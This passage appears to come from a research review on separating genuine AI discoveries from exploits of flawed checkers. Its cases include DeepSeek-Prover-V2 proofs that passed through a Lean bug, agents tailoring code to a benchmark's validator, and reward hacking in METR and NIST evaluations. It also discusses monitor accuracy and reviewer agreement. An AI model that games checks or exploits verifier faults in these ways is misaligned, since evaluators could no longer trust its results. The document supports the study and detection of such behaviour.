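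The size of the improvement is a much weaker test. A reported ratio of 1.25 contradicts the proof that 1.28 is the minimum, so a reviewer could reject it without examining the function, just as they could reject a GPU program reported to beat the hardware limit. A ratio of 1.505 would be 0.3% better than the old record and could come from either a real improvement or a function that is negative between the test points.

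### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems written in Lean, uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. The translator may have made a mistake, the original wording may have left out a detail, or the source may misstate what its author meant.

The collection's example is one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that does not factor, and asks whether infinitely many of its values are "(k−2)-power-free". For degree 5, this means that no prime's cube divides the value. Consider

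f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, so f(n) is always a multiple of 8, which is the cube of 2. None of its values qualifies, so the answer to the question as worded is no. A prover could prove this in a few lines, but the proof would be no use to a number theorist, who would assume that such cases don't count. After several attempts to formalize the problem, the collection's contributors added conditions that exclude them.

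A user on the Lean Zulip forum (2025) reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, had "proved" a faulty problem in the miniF2F benchmark by deriving a contradiction from the problem's assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the model did not have to solve the problem. A rival prover had failed to prove the same statement.

A small translation error can cause this. Suppose the translator is given the statement "if the fourth root of a is 2, then a is 16" and writes the root as a to the power 1/4. If Lean reads 1 and 4 as whole numbers, it rounds 1/4 down to 0. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the assumption becomes 1 = 2, and from that false assumption a prover can conclude that a is 16 or that a is 17.

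A program can look for this fault by trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, recommended that DeepSeek use its own models to search its benchmark for such problems. The assumptions in Problem 978 are consistent, so that search would not have exposed its fault, which can be found only by someone who knows the question's purpose.

### Erdős problems that experts accepted

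Problem 728 also had an unclear statement, but its solution held up. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that he had a proof from Aristotle, a Lean-based system made by Harmonic. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. After feedback on the first proof, the two systems produced another formal proof on 6 January.

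Lean could confirm the proof, but people had to settle what the problem was and whether the result was new. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. KoishiChan, a contributor who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, found none this time. Tao added that similar results had been proved by similar methods.

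The search for earlier work was necessary because some problems listed as "open" on the website have already been solved. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions in the literature. A novelty score that used the website as its reference set would have rated many old theorems as new.

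Another discovery concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a question about them that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and it returned a solution. Physics World calls the solution unusual. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that the people who had tried it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

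The approach could have scored high on a measure of how far a proof departs from earlier attempts, but a bad proof could have too, since most unusual approaches to an old problem presumably fail.

Surprise at the answer has the same weakness. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. An equally convincing but false disproof would have had the same Bayesian surprise, as with a coding error in AutoDiscovery.

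*LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that formal checking matters most for proofs discovered by AI, because only a formal check guarantees that the argument is correct. Its system formalized seven theorems from two papers, leaving no gaps in the proofs. The theorems cover four Erdős problems, including a well-known conjecture on primitive sets, and the formal proofs take up about 27,000 lines of Lean.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unexpected skill

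*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (April 2025) presented a large and a small version of a theorem-proving model, both trained with reinforcement learning. The large model solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench, which are written in Lean. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper reports that the small model unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one had not. The small model often used two Lean terms for handling the sizes of sets, and neither term appeared in the large model's proofs. The paper interprets this as a technique the small model had learned.

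The results do look odd beside those on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the two models solved:

| | ProofNet, without written reasoning | ProofNet, with reasoning | PutnamBench, without written reasoning | PutnamBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 24.7% | 29.6% | 23 | 11 |
| Large model | 31.2% | 37.1% | 16 | 49 |

On ProofNet, a larger model and written reasoning both helped. On PutnamBench, the small model did better without written reasoning than with it, and beat the large model when neither used it. A model of expected scores based on the other results would have flagged the small model's score of 23 without reasoning. Without the 13 extra problems, that score would be 10, which fits the pattern.

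The paper came up on Lean Zulip on the afternoon of 30 April. Less than 20 hours later, a reader who had tried the small model pointed out that two proofs in the paper's appendix did not seem to work. Both relied on a command that searches for a useful next step, and little else in them proved anything substantial. Other users confirmed within about three hours that the proofs were incomplete.

The Lean Zulip discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) records how they traced the cause over the next two days. When the search command fails, it leaves a gap in the proof, which Lean should report. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, certain other steps in a proof could suppress this warning and keep the theorem from reaching the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program relied on Lean's messages, so it accepted the proof when no warning appeared.

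Thomas Zhu, one of the users, first thought that the terms for set sizes were a coincidence, but his tests showed that they helped trigger the fault. He suggested that the model had learned something, but that it was "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

This diagnosis comes from Lean users who reproduced the fault, not from DeepSeek. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's provers, replied on 2 May that he would check with the authors, and that he had not seen the search command in proofs by the previous model. The users could examine only two of the 13 proofs because DeepSeek had not published the rest. Zhu strongly suspected that the others had the same fault but could not test them.

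The fault probably had little effect on the main results. DeepSeek had released 439 proofs for miniF2F, and the users found only one that exploited the fault. Rute expected the large model's count of 49 to be about right, because the paper linked the suspicious terms only to the small model.

Rute also listed the checks that would have caught the bad proofs. Running Lean's command to list the axioms a theorem depends on would have worked, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. The strictest standard tool, lean4checker, would have missed the fault if used alone, because it rechecks theorems that Lean has stored, and Lean had not stored these.

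DeepSeek's researchers noticed the right anomaly, so surprise worked well as a flag, but they mistook the anomaly for a discovery. Reading the proofs raised doubts about that interpretation, and running the proofs through other checks settled the question.

### Proof length and size of advance

People picked out the odd results in these episodes by reading them or comparing totals, without a novelty or surprise formula. They could easily have scored each proof on how short it was for its problem and how big the claimed advance was.

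A case from September 2026 seems ideal for the first. Anthropic had announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits then found a fault in Lean that made a proof short enough for a book's margin appear as checked. The short proof is invalid, although the theorem is true.

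| Result | Label | Unusually short proof? | Unusually big advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set in three dimensions | Discovery | Not the point of the result | No, only the smallest term improved |
| Erdős Problem 1051, posed in 1980 and solved by AI | Discovery | No, 8,513 lines in Lean | Yes |
| miniF2F problem with contradictory assumptions | Exploit | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof | Exploit | No, at least 90 lines | No |
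| DeepSeek's 13 extra PutnamBench problems | Exploit in the two proofs tested | Unknown for most | Yes |
| Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Exploit, made on purpose | Yes, extremely | Yes, if it were real |

A short proof is a better warning sign than the size of the advance, which flags discoveries and exploits alike. But looking for short proofs misses the faulty miniF2F proof, which was padded with steps that never ran. It would also flag real discoveries on problems that turn out to be easier than expected.

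### Checking proofs in large numbers

By autumn 2026 AI systems were producing more proofs than experts could comfortably read. Checking a single proof by reading it can be quick. Quanta Magazine describes how Tao objected to a proof that Wouter van Doorn had produced without AI and posted on Bloom's website, and how van Doorn persuaded him in a rapid exchange of comments that it was right. But resolving this mistaken objection still took the time of two mathematicians who knew the subject.

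Asking other AI systems to review a proof is easier than formalizing it, but less reliable. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) went through several independent AI reviews before its author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize it. The model worked for eight days. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps that the reviews had missed in two of the arguments, and the model repaired them. The author concluded that informal agreement between AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness".

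Once the kernel has checked a formal proof of several thousand lines, a reviewer can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. *Formal Conjectures* also uses provers to help check these. Its maintainers periodically run AI systems on the collection, and a run either solves a problem or prompts a revision of the statement, so an unexpectedly easy solution is a useful reason to reread it.

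*ProofGate* combines several checks in one program and applies them to 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover. The program inspects the axioms behind each proof, looks for banned commands, searches for counterexamples to the statement, and estimates how well the formal statement matches the informal one. The last check gives only a score, so a person may still have to decide whether the two match.

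Screening is looser for problems not yet in Lean. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open before human experts evaluated the results. In the survey's count of AI activity on these problems up to 30 June 2026, formalization, literature search and collaboration with people each had more entries than AI working alone.

As formal proofs get longer, mathematicians have to rely more on Lean to check them correctly, because nobody can read 13 million lines. The fault that Trail of Bits found affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have fixed it in the test release of version 4.34.0. Rechecking old proofs with the repaired version, or with a separately written checker that doesn't share the fault, would expose any that depended on it.

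## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases a measure picked out something odd, and people then needed other evidence to find out what it was.

| Case | Measure | Computed from | Flagged an exploit? | Flagged a discovery? | What told them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved programs | Researchers' surprise | Their expectations of the search | Yes, Feldt's braking controllers | Yes, Hodjat's short program | Tracing the force calculation; running every input |
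| Delivery plans (imaginary) | Ritchie's criteria | Ratings of typicality and value | Yes, if the trackers supply the value | Yes | Timing the parcels |
| Goals in *NHL 26* | Novelty | Distance from earlier ways of scoring | Yes, six known ones | Not tested | Comparison with playtesters' findings |
| AutoDiscovery | Bayesian surprise | A language model's beliefs before and after a test | Would flag a coding error | Yes, a signal in cancer data | Follow-up by researchers at Providence |
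| Move 37 | Surprisal | A model of human moves | No exploit, but an unsound move scored the same | Yes | The rest of the game and another Go program |
| GPU programs | Speed beyond the hardware limit | The chip's speed and the work required | Only the few that were too fast | Not if the limit is right | Reading the code and stricter tests |
| Chess puzzles | Counter-intuitiveness | How deep a chess engine has to search | Yes, boards with pointless checks | Yes | People looking at the boards |
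| Traffic and COVID policies | Distance from a trusted policy | Probabilities of actions | Better than chance on average | Not tested separately | The true reward |
| Diamonds in a vault | "Dirtiness" probe | A model's internal activity | Nearly all | About half of the real diamonds | Labels withheld from the probe |
| Rubric training | Surprisal | The model's current answers | Only early in training | Not tested | A score without the added bias |
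| DeepSeek's extra proofs | Unexpected success | Results of the larger model | Yes, but its makers took it for a discovery | None to flag | Rechecking in Lean |

Only a few of these measures were applied to exploits and discoveries together, and those usually flagged both, except for the hardware limit. The last column lists information that the measure in that row did not use.

The cases differ most in how easily people could get that information. Lean users had it within days, using tools anyone can run. Getting it for AutoDiscovery's cancer signal took a medical research team. For the policies, the diamonds and the rubrics, it existed only because the researchers had written the true reward, withheld the labels or added the bias. A developer who trains a model on an ordinary rubric has no clean score to compare with.

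### Why unlike results can get the same score

Let b be what a measure records about a result, such as a robot's finishing point. Let e be the expectations it compares b with, such as an archive, a trend line or a set of beliefs. The score is then

s = f(b, e).

If an exploit and a discovery have the same b, they get the same score s, whatever the formula f is. Performance on the intended objective is not an input to f. If f changes smoothly, results with nearly the same b also get nearly the same score.

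Sometimes the exploit and the discovery differ in a fact that nobody recorded. The vibrating robot and the bounding robot finished in almost the same place, but a designer who also counted footfalls could tell them apart. Recording more doesn't help when the behaviour is identical and only the designer's intention differs. The COVID policy that tightened restrictions early is a discovery if political cost doesn't matter and an exploit if it does. The policy is the same either way, so a novelty or surprise measure would give it the same score however much detail was recorded.

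### When a score can separate them

The argument doesn't rule out a measure that works most of the time. In a field where exploits tend to look stranger than discoveries, a high novelty score could be evidence of an exploit, just as a fever is evidence of infection even though a thermometer doesn't detect infection itself.

The diamond experiment shows roughly how useful such a tendency is. The threshold that caught 96.5% of the fake diamonds would, by the earlier estimate, also have rejected about 47% of the real ones. If one apparent success in five is fake, a flag raises the chance of a fake from 20% to 34%, while no flag lowers it to under 2%. The probe therefore gives much stronger evidence when it clears a diamond than when it flags one.

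Very large gains are a warning sign in some fields. A few early results in *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on making software faster, showed speed-ups far larger than any that its checks confirmed. One agent had studied how the benchmark's validator ran the program and tailored the code to it. But this kind of evidence holds only for a particular field and generation of optimizers. Hodjat's program also looked too good to be true, but it was correct.

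An expectation can also contain part of the intended objective, such as the designer's belief that a walking robot stays on its feet. A limit on what is physically or mathematically possible provides similar information. In the formula, the missing information enters through e.

NIST deliberately supplied such information when it used language models to review agents' runs for cheating. In one security task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead it flooded the server with random data, and the scoring program accepted this because the server stopped responding. The reviewer models became significantly more reliable when NIST gave them the intended solution to each task.

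Even so, a departure from the intended solution did not prove that an agent had cheated, because an honest new solution would also differ from the expected one. While NIST was still developing its rules, it told reviewer models to flag every success that differed from the expected solution. It wanted the models to be "overzealous", and people then went through the flags.

*PERFOPT-Bench* suggests a test that is closer to what designers want: replacing the benchmark's data with equivalent data. A real optimization should keep most of its benefit, whereas code fitted to the original data should lose it. The test does not measure how unusual the code is.

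### A record score with three explanations

Suppose an optimizer returns a record score. An engineer considers three explanations: luck, a genuine advance and a faulty checker. Before seeing the result, the engineer gave a probability of 0.98 to luck explaining whatever score came up, and 0.01 to each of the other two. Luck is very unlikely to produce a record, but either of the others is quite likely to. The engineer then repeats the test on an independent checker, which also reports a record.

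| | Luck | Genuine advance | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the record | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a record score | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Belief after the record** | 0.089 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Probability that the second checker also reports a record | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| **Belief after the second checker** | 0.0002 | 0.947 | 0.053 |

The first result has a large Bayesian surprise, about 3.3 nats, and nearly all of it comes from ruling out luck. The advance and the fault remained equally likely after the record.

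The repeat raises the probability of an advance to about 95%, yet its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.6 nats. An engineer who ranked observations by surprise would put the record far above the repeat, even though the repeat settled the question. The likelihood ratio is what separates the advance from the fault, and it is 1 (0.5/0.5) for the record and 18 (0.9/0.05) for the repeat.

If the second checker did not report a record, the probability of the fault would rise to about 76% and that of the advance would fall to 8%. The repeat is therefore worth doing whatever the result.

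This works only if the second checker is independent. If it shared the first checker's fault, it would report a record with probability 0.9 under both explanations, and the odds would stay even. Rerunning Sakana's kernels on the same evaluation code would have had this problem.

The starting beliefs matter just as much. If the engineer had thought faults were ten times as common as advances, a fault would still be ten times as likely as an advance after the record, however surprising the record was.

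### A queue of 198 runs

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 100 are exploits and 10 are discoveries. A detector flags 90% of each group and 1% of the ordinary runs.

| | All runs | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Discoveries | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ordinary runs | 9,890 | 99 | – |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 198 | 11 |

The detector's queue is about 50 times shorter than the full list, and half of its runs are worth reviewing, compared with about 1% of the full list. But exploits outnumber discoveries by ten to one in both. A reviewer who called every unusual run in the queue an exploit would be right 91% of the time but miss all nine discoveries.

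A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. METR (2025) tested language-model monitors on MALT, a collection of agent runs that people had labelled. The best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the other runs. At those rates, the company's queue would have about 500 false alarms and 80 to 90 exploits. For detecting reward hacking alone, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.96. METR did not report separate results for unexpected honest solutions, which a monitor would be most likely to mistake for exploits.

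### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that dismissing a discovery costs the company $100,000 and accepting an exploit costs $50,000. Rejecting all 198 flagged runs would cost $900,000, and accepting them all would cost $4.5 million. If the reviewers made no mistakes, reviewing every run would be cheaper than rejecting them all as long as each check cost less than about $4,500. Accepting every run would be cheaper than rejecting them all only if dismissing a discovery cost more than ten times as much as accepting an exploit.

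These sums treat each mistake as a single event, but an accepted exploit can spread. Sakana's system reused earlier kernels as examples, so a kernel that exploited the checker could influence many later ones. The harm from dismissing a discovery is harder to see. The search may find the discovery again, but if it doesn't, the company is unlikely to notice the loss, because people rarely check what they have rejected.

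Evaluators of AI models face the same choice. METR (2026) found that leaving out the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Without those runs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also had reason to doubt the highest estimate, which counted cheating as success, because the model's other benchmark scores did not put it far ahead of its rivals.

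Strict rules can exclude honest work too. NIST told agents in one security benchmark not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. It later decided agents should be able to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. The revised instructions also reduced false alarms in its reviews.

In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two language models read the code of 453 GPU kernels that had beaten PyTorch under stricter tests, and both flagged the same six. Human reviewers found that four were exploits and two were legitimate kernels written for a particular input shape. Automatically rejecting all six would have discarded the two legitimate kernels, while reviewing them took little work. An exploit that either model missed would not have been among the six. When the researchers generated new kernels to replace the four exploits without showing the test inputs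 to the model writing them, the exploits no longer worked.

### How much work reviewers have to do

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for a review of machine-made results. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, made a quick first selection, and specialists then examined 27 candidates closely.

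Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 came out as follows:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct for the intended problem, at least in part, and apparently new | 5 |

The 50 answers in the second row are in effect exploits, since they satisfied a flawed or misread statement but missed its purpose. They outnumber the five apparent discoveries by ten to one, the same ratio as in the imaginary queue. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature.

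The longest step, longer than checking the mathematics, was finding out whether each answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During this work, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. A measure of how surprising the answers were would not have shortened this step, because it required knowledge of old papers and of what Erdős had in mind.

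METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two ways of choosing runs for people to read. One picked runs with unusually high scores, and the other used a language model to look for cheating in the transcripts. Both had a very high false-positive rate, so METR used them only as filters. In a set of runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two exploits, the language model alone found two more, and the score rule alone found one more.

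Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples. The score rule found three exploits, the language model found four, and two were in both, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which would include one exploit that neither method found. These counts are far too small for a reliable estimate, and the estimate would be too low if both methods tended to miss the same exploits. METR thinks it may have missed a significant share.

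Checking only high-scoring runs also misses failed attempts to cheat. METR's staff found far more attempts when they read every run in three groups of tasks where high scores had already led them to exploits. Scores were no use for finding exploits on pass-or-fail tasks, because an exploit and an honest solution both score 1.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. AISI also runs a language-model monitor. To estimate how much the monitor misses, AISI tests it on cases of cheating that people found by hand. The checking delays AISI's results, and AISI worries that faster model releases will leave too little time for this checking.

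### Whether reviewers agree

Raw agreement is misleading when most runs lack the behavior being detected. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested a detector for agents checking their own work. The detector and a human reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. But the reviewer had found such checks in only six runs, so a detector that never flagged a run would have agreed on 75, or 93%.

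Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "yes", then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here p is 0.827 and c is 0.758, so κ is only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even 0.29 may overstate the agreement, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and often confirmed all of a run's labels in one step.

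Agreement between human judges, measured by κ, varies widely between studies. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed coding runs that a language model had written as examples of cheating or honest work. They accepted about 81% of the runs, with a κ of 0.82. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had 247 online annotators look for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between agents. Pairs of annotators who read the same conversation agreed on 68% of the yes-or-no questions, with a κ of 0.27. The gap could be due to the engineers' knowledge of the subject, or to the annotators mostly having to judge tone and motive. Deciding whether an odd result is a discovery or an exploit probably falls somewhere between the two tasks.

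*Hippo* (2026) comes closest to that decision. Two people examined 200 runs that a benchmark of website tasks had accepted as successes. A language model had judged 100 of them genuine and flagged the other 100 as lucky. The two people agreed on a clear verdict for every run the model had called genuine and for 94 of the flagged runs, and they confirmed that 86 of the flagged runs were lucky. The six unresolved cases were all flagged runs, which are the ones reviewers spend their time on.

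More reviewers would not settle every case. METR found that agents on one programming task often tried to read the answers from the machine, although no answers were stored there. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but was not sure that looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.
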